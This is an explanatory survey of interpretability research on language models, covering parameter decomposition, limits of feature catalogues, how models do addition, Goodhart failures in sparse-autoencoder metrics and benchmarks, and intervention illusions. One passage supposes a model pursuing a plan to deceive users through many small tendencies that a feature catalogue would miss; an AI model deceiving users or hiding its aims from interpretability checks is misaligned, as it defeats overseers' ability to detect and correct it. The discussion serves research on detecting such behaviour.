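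The decomposition also depends on the balance between accuracy and brevity. In the toy network with 100 functions, a stronger penalty on importance made the stochastic method split the output weights into roughly one part per function. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the LessWrong forum attributes that result to a mathematical bug, but researchers still have to choose a balance. Subcomponents affect the output by different amounts, and leaving out more of the weak ones gives a shorter description. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future versions could offer a range of descriptions, from rough to complete.

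Researchers must also decide which subcomponents to group into one component. The grouping method has a setting that balances the number of components against their complexity, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. Two circuits that are always active together would be hard to separate at any setting. Even a good grouping only identifies the parts. The paper's graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so the graphs alone are not enough to calculate the model's output.

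The hardest choice is how much adversarial robustness to require. With too little, explanations of individual inputs may not combine into an explanation of the whole model. But too strict a requirement may rule out good explanations, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from thousands of inactive parts until the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues propose basing the requirement on which parts people are likely to remove in practice, and for which inputs. They accept that the inactive parts contribute slightly to the output, but would leave them out of the description because this makes it far shorter and its predictions fail only in very rare cases.

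## Computation that no single feature stands for

Methods that decompose a network's activations or parameters produce a list of parts, and researchers usually try to label each part. In 2024 Lewis Smith criticised the strong feature hypothesis, the view behind the hope that a long enough list would describe the whole network. Smith accepts that few researchers may hold this view in full, but argues that some research plans depend on it. Elhage and colleagues, for example, had suggested that researchers might show a network to be safe by listing everything it represents and checking each entry.

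### What the hypothesis assumes

The hypothesis combines several claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Networks encode many properties as directions (the weak linear representation hypothesis) | Strong |
| A layer can encode more properties than it has dimensions (superposition) | Demonstrated in toy networks and fairly uncontroversial for language models |
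| Networks encode everything they represent as directions (the strong linear representation hypothesis) | Speculative, with apparent counterexamples |
| Each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation | Plausible for many latents, with little reason to expect it of all |
| All of a network's computation runs on these representations | Rarely stated and hard to test |

The weak hypothesis and superposition explain why a list of latents can be long and informative. The list covers everything the network represents only if the strong hypothesis also holds. Even then, it would account for everything the network does only if all the network's computation operates on these representations.

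Finding many directions does little to support the strong hypothesis, because linear methods would miss anything else. The weekday circle is a counterexample only to versions of the hypothesis that exclude planes. In a discussion of Smith's essay, one reader suggested that MLPs are also a counterexample, since they clearly do useful work and are not linear. A defender can reply that this work still consists of turning some directions into others, and that anything else an MLP does is noise. Researchers can test that reply by removing whatever their latents leave out. If the network then performs worse, what they removed wasn't just noise.

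The strong hypothesis also affects how many features researchers expect to have to catalogue. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more to find. One reason to think so is that a model can state facts for which nobody has found a latent. But this is evidence of missing latents only if a model needs a separate direction for every fact it knows.

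### What a label can leave out

Smith's first example is a program's loop counter. Suppose a network doubles a number four times within a single pass, and one direction tracks how many doublings it has done. The counter has an exact role, since it determines when the doubling stops. But it reaches 2 in every calculation that needs at least two doublings, whether the text is about money or bacteria. Someone looking for a common theme in the text that activates it would find none, and a method that ranks latents by how well such themes predict their activity would rank it near the bottom. The counter is therefore compatible with the strong linear representation hypothesis but not with the idea that each direction has a meaning of its own. Smith gives no example from a real language model, but sees no reason to rule one out unless a single pass can only do shallow computations.

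The second example comes from Smith's work with SAEs on small Pythia models. To predict "are" after "The parents that the teacher met", a model has to track that "parents" is plural. Some latents seemed to do this, but the text that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower than a plural noun. A label based on that text would have missed what the latents did in this circuit. The observation is informal. The latents might have one general meaning that their strongest examples obscure, or they might have different meanings in different circuits. Only the second explanation would contradict the idea that each latent has a single meaning.

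Suppose a latent fires on all Arabic text and the network uses it to continue in Arabic. Knowing this doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic. It might only check for letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain. A defender of catalogues could add the connections between latents, so that earlier latents explain the Arabic one. This works if each step is simple enough to describe. If a step depends on thousands of small effects that have no shorter description, the catalogue includes the result of the computation but doesn't explain how the network produces it.

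### Tacit representation

Smith's objection to the idea that all computation uses explicit representations comes from Dennett, whose account of real patterns allowed one system to have several true descriptions. In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Spitzer explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that a system represents something explicitly when it stores a physical item with that meaning and can use it. It implicitly represents whatever follows logically from the stored items. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

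A system tacitly represents how to do something when the way it is built makes it do that thing. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the numbers someone enters, the answer and some intermediate results, but not the rules of arithmetic, which it follows because engineers designed its circuits to do so. Spitzer points out that a calculator that looked up every sum in a table would be different, because the table's entries would be explicit representations.

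Chess programs provide a less obvious case. Dennett reported that a programmer had said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was a good prediction of how the program played, although nothing in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways this could happen:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and moves the queen only if no other piece has a good enough move. Its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it often reaches the queen too soon.
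- The program uses poor tactics to control the centre of the board. Good opponents respond by threatening its knights, and only the queen can protect them.
- The program executes an instruction to move the queen early but never represents that instruction to itself, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching.

A list of what the program represents during a game would include the positions of the pieces but not the queen habit. In the first case, changing the scoring would remove the habit, and in the second, it might disappear against a weaker opponent. To learn this, researchers would have to study how the program chooses its moves and sometimes its opponent as well.

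Cummins denies that executing a rule is enough for a program to know or believe it. Spitzer counts the calculator's circuits as a real representation because they carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of doing so. A catalogue of activation directions would omit the rule whichever of them is right.

Smith applies the idea to neural networks that play chess. A network might have a direction for the position of each knight but none for the rule about how knights move, because a collection of circuits produces legal knight moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because the search found better outcomes, it must represent the decision somewhere but may not represent the reason anywhere. The example doesn't transfer directly to language models, which have no separate search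 program, but it shows that a system can act for reasons it doesn't represent.

### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test for language models because its rules are known, so researchers can look for where a model stores them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They swapped activations between prompts to find which parts of each model affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Keeping about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers was enough for correct answers.

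The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. Many of the plots showed simple patterns, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to particular digits, to remainders after division by a small number, or to problems in which both numbers are the same. A few such patterns can be enough to identify an answer. For 226 − 68, if one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 is the only number that fits all three.

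An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons matched to one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems that heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

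The switching-off experiments are good evidence that these neurons matter for the problems their labels describe, but the labels are approximate. A neuron counted as a match if the heuristic fitted 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most, and the researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking at the plots. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

### Rotation on a helix

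*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, add in a more orderly way, as does Llama 3.1 8B. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that a model's activation vector for a number *a* is approximately

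*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* *B*(*a*)

where *B*(*a*) is a list of nine numbers: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* places them in activation space. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and the paper uses the same word for several circles that share one line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced the vector for the first number with the fitted helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21. Using the new number's real vector raised it by 8.34, and using a standard nine-dimensional summary of the vectors raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the standard summary on three other tasks, including whole-number division, so it probably isn't the model's complete representation of numbers.

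Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds using the clock algorithm from the work on modular addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two inputs to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn this into an answer. On the circle with period 10, consecutive numbers are 36 degrees apart. For 36 + 59, the inputs are at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to one and a half turns and land on 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle with period 100, consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so it separates 95 from 94 poorly but from 85 much better.

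The evidence is stronger for the variables than for the operation that combines them. On the final token, a helix for the sum sometimes reproduced the model's behaviour better than a standard summary with three times as many dimensions. But the researchers could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suggest that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

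### Two parallel paths

In the third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million latents and graphed how the latents affect each other. For addition, they describe one path that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit exactly.

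The last-digit path works like a lookup table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports latents that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these favour answers that end in 5. The estimate then only needs to narrow the total to ten consecutive numbers. If the total of 36 and 59 is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. Handling the last digits separately makes the table much smaller. If order doesn't matter, there are 55 pairs of last digits, compared with 5,050 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

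A cross-layer transcoder can also introduce a structure like a lookup table that isn't in the original model, as it did in the toy network whose second step it skipped. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. They also say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

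### Do the accounts conflict?

| Account | Parts | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Individual neurons | How a neuron comes to respond to a property of the result |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles and a line | How the MLPs combine two helices |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Latents of a transcoder | How closely the latents match the original model's steps |

The accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. An explanation can't start with a neuron that fires when a sum ends in 5, because something must already have combined the last digits of the two numbers. The helix is a candidate for how this happens. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 10 and fires only near the top of its wave would look like a last-digit heuristic, and one that responds to the line or the circle with period 100 could look like a range heuristic. Kantamneni and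 Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of such waves and lines, and the formulas preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real values. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic representations, but consider them only part of a mechanism that includes many heuristics.

Similarly, the two paths in Haiku could correspond to the fine and coarse parts of a helix, but nobody has shown that they do, and the two accounts describe different models.

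Small networks give another reason to be cautious about treating heuristics as the basic units. The neurons in Yip and colleagues' modular addition networks together approximate an integral, but someone who examined them one at a time might call them a bag of heuristics. The neurons in GPT-J might work together similarly, or they might be a loose collection that happens to be accurate enough, and plots of individual neurons can't show which is true.

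Researchers disagree about whether the models use a single method for addition. If later layers read the sum from a helix, moving the helix to a different total should change the answer to that total, whichever two numbers the prompt contains. If separate heuristics raise the scores of answers directly, moving the helix should only partly work, because the heuristics that respond to the original numbers would still raise the original answer's score. The existing experiments suggest that GPT-J fits the first account better than Llama 3.1 8B does, and both accounts could be partly true of the same model.

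All of these explanations also depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. The open models treat each number in these experiments as one token, but Gemma 2 9B uses a token for each digit and must combine them another way. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, examined accuracy digit by digit and concluded that language models use a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. A model writes the leading digits of an answer first, so it has to anticipate whether the columns to the right will produce a carry. Looking one column ahead isn't always enough. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they carry into the hundreds depends on the units. With random digits, this ambiguity affects 10% of columns when adding two numbers, 20% with three and 30% with four, which fits the finding that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails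 for more.

None of the accounts identifies a part of a model that stands for the rule of addition. In the helix account, the inputs and the sum are explicit and the rule is tacit, as in Dennett's calculator. The lookup table in Haiku is harder to classify. Spitzer would count its entries as explicit if the model consults them. But if a latent for 6 and 9 only raises the scores of answers ending in 5, the model executes the entry without consulting it, and Cummins distinguishes executing from representing. Someone could list all 55 entries without noticing that they give the last digits of sums.

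### Using an incomplete catalogue

Catalogues are still useful despite these objections, and Smith, who works on SAEs, doesn't claim otherwise. Whether incompleteness matters depends on what researchers want to establish. To show that a model represents something, they only need to find one representation and test it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found latents for Texas between the ones for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, even though the graph leaves out much of the model and there is also a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

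Showing that a model *lacks* something is much harder. If researchers search a catalogue for a plan to deceive users and find nothing, the catalogue may have missed the representation, or the behaviour may not depend on one. A bacterium's many separate responses together help it survive and reproduce, though it contains no representation of that goal. A language model could likewise pursue an aim through many small tendencies, each with a harmless label. Researchers would then have to look for the aim in the model's behaviour across many situations, as the chess programmer did with the queen.

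## Goodhart's law: when scores stop tracking true descriptions

Nobody has a list of the variables that a language model computes with, so researchers can't check a dictionary of latents against one. They rely on scores, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds activation vectors or how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. These scores are useful as long as SAEs that do better on them also come closer to the network's variables. This becomes less safe to assume as researchers optimise a score more heavily.

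In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Variant | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for whatever else raises them, including luck | The top student in one exam was probably also lucky |
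| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a region where the usual relationship doesn't hold | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Someone acts on the system in a way that changes how the measure and the goal are connected | A teacher raises the grades without teaching anything |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with different goals, exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

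The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is unavoidable for any inexact measure. In its simplest form, the measure is the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, noise accounts on average for half the amount by which a score exceeds the mean. An SAE that scores 10 points above the mean would then be only about 5 points above the mean on the goal.

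Someone looking for computational primitives wants a description in the variables the network uses, and each score is a proxy for that goal. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss interpretability, so the last column of the next table is an interpretation, not a finding of the papers behind these cases.

| Proxy | How researchers optimise it | Variant the failure most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error at a given L0 | They train SAEs to reduce it and compare designs by it | Extremal |
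| Automated interpretability scores | They prefer SAEs and methods that score higher | Regressional |
| Benchmark results from a single run | They adopt the design that comes first | Regressional |
| Success of an intervention | They train a direction to maximise it | Causal, with an extremal element |

None of these cases needs the adversarial variant, because an SAE is not an agent with goals of its own.

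### Better reconstruction from worse latents

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. They count the design with the lower error at the same L0 as better, and treat L0 itself as a matter of preference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested both assumptions on artificial activation vectors with known contents.

Their smallest example has five properties, encoded along perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present 40% of the time, so an average of two are present at once. The first tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four properties moved away from the correct directions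 and towards the first property's direction. When the first property instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents moved away from its direction.

An example with two properties shows why this happens. Suppose property A has the direction (1, 0), property B has the direction (0, 1), and B occurs half the time alone and half the time with A. One dictionary has a latent for each property. The other keeps the latent for A but replaces the latent for B with a mixture, (0.6, 0.8). As before, strengths can't be negative and the offsets are zero. The table gives each dictionary's squared error when the SAE may use one latent per input and when it may use two.

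| Input | One latent: separate | One latent: mixed | Two latents: separate | Two latents: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |

With one active latent, the correct dictionary must leave out either A or B when both are present. The mixed dictionary gets both slightly wrong, which gives a lower total error. With two active latents, the correct dictionary makes no errors and the advantage of mixing disappears. The same hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents, but here the dictionary is large enough and the limit is on how many latents can be active.

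The larger experiment used 50 properties with random correlations between them, and 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every property. At an L0 of 18, it learned some mixtures but still had many correct latents. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, but the SAE would still look better on the usual plot than a dictionary of the true directions limited to the same L0. The SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, and the correct dictionary's was 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true directions, although their latents barely resembled those directions.

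This resembles extremal Goodhart. When an SAE can use enough latents per input, the correct dictionary also reconstructs well. With too few, an incorrect dictionary reconstructs better, so further training on reconstruction error moves the latents away from the true directions. The L1 penalty can also favour the wrong latents when L0 isn't too low, as it did when latents for object types incurred a smaller penalty than latents for the colour and shape that the network computed with.

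Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proposed a score for finding the right L0 when the true directions are unknown. Most properties are absent from any given input, so most latents in a good dictionary should have projections near zero on a typical activation vector. Latents that mix many properties will have larger projections. To compute the score, they rank all the projections from largest to smallest and take the value some way down the list. This value should be small for a good dictionary. In the toy model with 50 properties, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

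They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 classification tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their latents are mixtures. This evidence is weaker than the toy result because it only shows that two proxies agree. In one layer of Gemma, the score had no clear minimum at the point where classification was best. Some latents may also need a higher L0 than others, so that no single value is right for the whole dictionary. The toy properties had perpendicular directions, so the toy experiments leave out interference from superposition.

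### Reconstruction errors that seemed worse than random

Reconstruction error measures how far an SAE's copy is from the original activation vector, but not how much the difference affects the network. An informal experiment on GPT-2 in 2024 seemed to show that SAE errors were unusually harmful. The experimenter replaced activation vectors in the residual stream with the SAE's copies, and separately with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. Across 2 million tokens, the SAE's copies changed the model's next-word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence.

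SAEs often produce vectors that are slightly too short, but this did not cause the gap, since changing only the length had almost no effect. The gap also remained when the experimenter replaced the vector for a single token, so it did not depend on errors building up over a long text. It was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

The experimenter offered several explanations, including that random vectors were an unfair comparison. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions but its activations vary in only 500 of them, and later layers mostly ignore the rest. A random error spreads evenly over all 1,000, so about half of its squared length falls where it has little effect. The SAE's copy and the original activation both lie in the 500 dimensions that later layers use, so all of the SAE's error does too.

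Later work partly supported this explanation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reproduced the original gap, then repeated the comparison with random changes that follow the natural variation of the activations more closely. The effects of these changes were generally much closer to those of the SAE's errors, and in layer 6 they were nearly the same. The results still varied a lot between layers, which the new comparison doesn't explain. To the extent that the original comparison caused the gap, the finding isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because training had not pushed the errors in an especially harmful direction.

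Another experiment suggests that SAEs miss something about how activations are organised. GPT-2's real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made by combining SAE latents. These behaved more like real activations when the combinations copied statistical and geometric properties of the latents, but they still lacked the plateaus. A list of active latents may allow a good reconstruction and still omit some structure that affects how the network responds.

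### High scores on untrained networks

An automated interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires. If high scores showed that an SAE had found variables the network learned to use, SAEs trained on an untrained network should score much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

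- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random parameters that match the mean and variance of the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model described each latent using text that activated it. The model was then given new text with some words marked and judged whether those words activated the latent. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

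In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The trained and random models were also much closer to each other on reconstruction measures than either was to the control. The random models couldn't predict text at all, so these scores alone aren't evidence that an SAE has found the parts of a useful computation.

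The latents did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that fires only on "man" and three bits for one that fires equally on eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. A latent for a single word is very easy to describe, so it scores well even though it may reveal nothing about what the network learned.

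Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have such latents. Language is already sparse, because any particular word or topic is absent from most text, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. Random layers may also make their inputs sparser. Toy experiments gave some support to both ideas but did not show which matters more in transformers.

An earlier, informal test on Pythia-70M had seemed more reassuring. Researchers trained SAEs on the model's MLPs, then randomised the model's parameters and trained a second set, which looked bad. Most latents in the second set fired on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single token, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the other parameters, the best latents fired on a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

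Differences in model size and method help reconcile the two results. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for randomised versions of the smallest models, including Pythia-70M, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had also found that the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The informal test used MLPs instead of the residual stream, and people read examples from individual latents instead of averaging an automated score. They could see that most latents had no clear pattern and that the best ones were tied to particular words, which an average score can hide.

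SAEs can also score well when some of their own parts are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with ones in which the encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values. When a classifier could use five latents at a time, the partly random SAEs scored only 3% to 8% lower. An SAE whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random start preserved the model's predictions about as well as a fully trained one, and sometimes better.

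These results show what optimising the proxy would select for, but they don't demonstrate Goodhart's law because they concern the proxy before anyone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that regressional effects are worse when a measure depends on some other cause as well as the goal. An automated interpretability score depends on whether an SAE has found meaningful variables, but also on how many of its latents track single words. Researchers who keep the SAE with the highest score may therefore be choosing the one with more single-word latents.

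### An audit of the benchmarks

SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs, combines several proxies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of them, which work as follows.

- **Sparse probing**, in two versions, trains a classifier to detect a property such as language or profession from a few latents. One version uses 5 datasets and the other 113.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents most associated with gender.
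- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures whether that classifier suffers more than related ones.
- **Automated interpretability** scores descriptions of latents.
- **RAVEL** measures whether changing latents alters one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference in the scores was noise. When two SAEs are tested once each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

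| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs would have to differ by nearly the whole average score for researchers to reliably tell them apart. Noise this large leads to regressional Goodhart. Suppose researchers test four equally good SAEs once each and keep the one that scores highest. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest score is on average about one standard deviation too high. For TPP, this would inflate the score by about 0.02, or almost a quarter of its value.

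Because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin also used artificial activation vectors built from 16,384 known directions. Some of the properties these directions represented formed hierarchies, in which a specific property could occur only with a more general one. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of L0, and compared how each test ranked them with how they ranked by the match between their latents and the true directions. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

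Sparse probing did fairly well on properties defined by combining two or three of the known ones, where the correlation reached 0.87 with 16 latents. On single properties, the test was too easy to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so the better SAEs tended to score lower.

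The third check followed SAEs for Gemma 2 2B during training. TPP and SCR with 500 latents both fell, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin then compared four versions of the nested dictionary design, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and one RAVEL score. On several other measures, the best version was different for each of the three starting points.

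Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that most of the other tests are too noisy to guide small changes in design. The case against SCR and TPP is strong because they fail in several independent ways. The evidence on the remaining tests is more limited because the training comparisons all used one layer of one language model. Automated interpretability and RAVEL also couldn't be run on the artificial data, since they need real text or a real model.

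Reconstruction error was the least noisy measure and separated the SAEs most clearly. But Chanin's earlier work with Garriga-Alonso showed that it can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for a correct one. A researcher who used only those two criteria to choose a measure would therefore pick the one with the best-documented failure.

### Interventions through a dormant pathway

Intervention scores can also be misleading, though they seem less vulnerable because interventions test what a part of the network does and not only how its activity looks. Researchers often train the direction they intervene on to make the intervention succeed, as in distributed alignment search. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) shows how such a direction can change a model's behaviour as intended without being part of its normal computation.

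Their example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output using three hidden neurons:

hidden layer = (*x*, 0, *x*)
output = −2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron)

Only the third neuron carries *x* to the output. The first also contains *x*, but it isn't connected to the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

The direction *v* = (1, −1, 0)/√2 involves only the first two neurons. We can run the network on 1 and replace the projection onto *v* with its value from a run on 5.

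1. The hidden layer for 1 is (1, 0, 1), and its projection onto *v* is 1/√2. For 5, the projection is 5/√2.
2. The difference is 4/√2, so the intervention adds 4/√2 × *v* = (2, −2, 0).
3. The hidden layer becomes (3, −2, 1).
4. The output is −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5.

The output is exactly what it would be if *v* carried the number. But the third neuron, which normally carries the number, hasn't changed. The intervention used the information in the first neuron to switch on the second, giving it a value it never has in ordinary runs.

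Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, using sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The model should finish the sentence with Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seems to play little part. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream to carry the signal. They measured how much swapping each one reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

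| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP's whole activation vector | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the later heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

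Swapping the MLP's whole activation vector slightly increased the preference for the correct name. If the MLP normally carried the signal, this swap should have reduced that preference at least as much as swapping one direction did. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to GPT-2's real activations. This had a larger effect than the direction in the real MLP, which suggests that the effect depended on the MLP's position in the network rather than on what it had learned.

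Intervening on the residual stream gave a much better result. All information from earlier layers passes through it at that point, so the signal could not have bypassed the intervention. The heads known to produce the signal were also the only ones in the layers examined whose contribution along the trained direction depended on the order of the names.

The same problem occurred with facts. For 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL to replace one answer with the other, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swapping the activation along that direction often changed the answer, although swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They proved that a small edit to the MLP's weights can have the same effect as each such swap. This could explain why an earlier editing method could change a fact by altering layers that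 didn't seem to store it.

### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that such effects are real facts about how networks represent information in distributed directions, and that a good method should be able to find them. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers.

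Their main technical objection is that the test for illusions can reject a good explanation. The test keeps only the part of a direction that later layers can read, and treats a much weaker effect as a warning sign. In the toy network, the third neuron is plainly the right answer, but the output depends on a combination of the second and third neurons, so only part of the third neuron's direction lies along what the output reads. In the example above, swapping the neuron itself changes the output from 1 to 5, while swapping only this part, at its reduced length, changes it from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the third neuron.

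The size of the drop depends on whether the part is rescaled to length one, as it was in the original code. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the same arithmetic then gives 5, which is no drop. The misleading direction *v* also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this network, so the objection still holds, though for a slightly different reason. Makelov and colleagues' argument about GPT-2 does not depend only on this test, because they also swapped the whole MLP and tried random weights.

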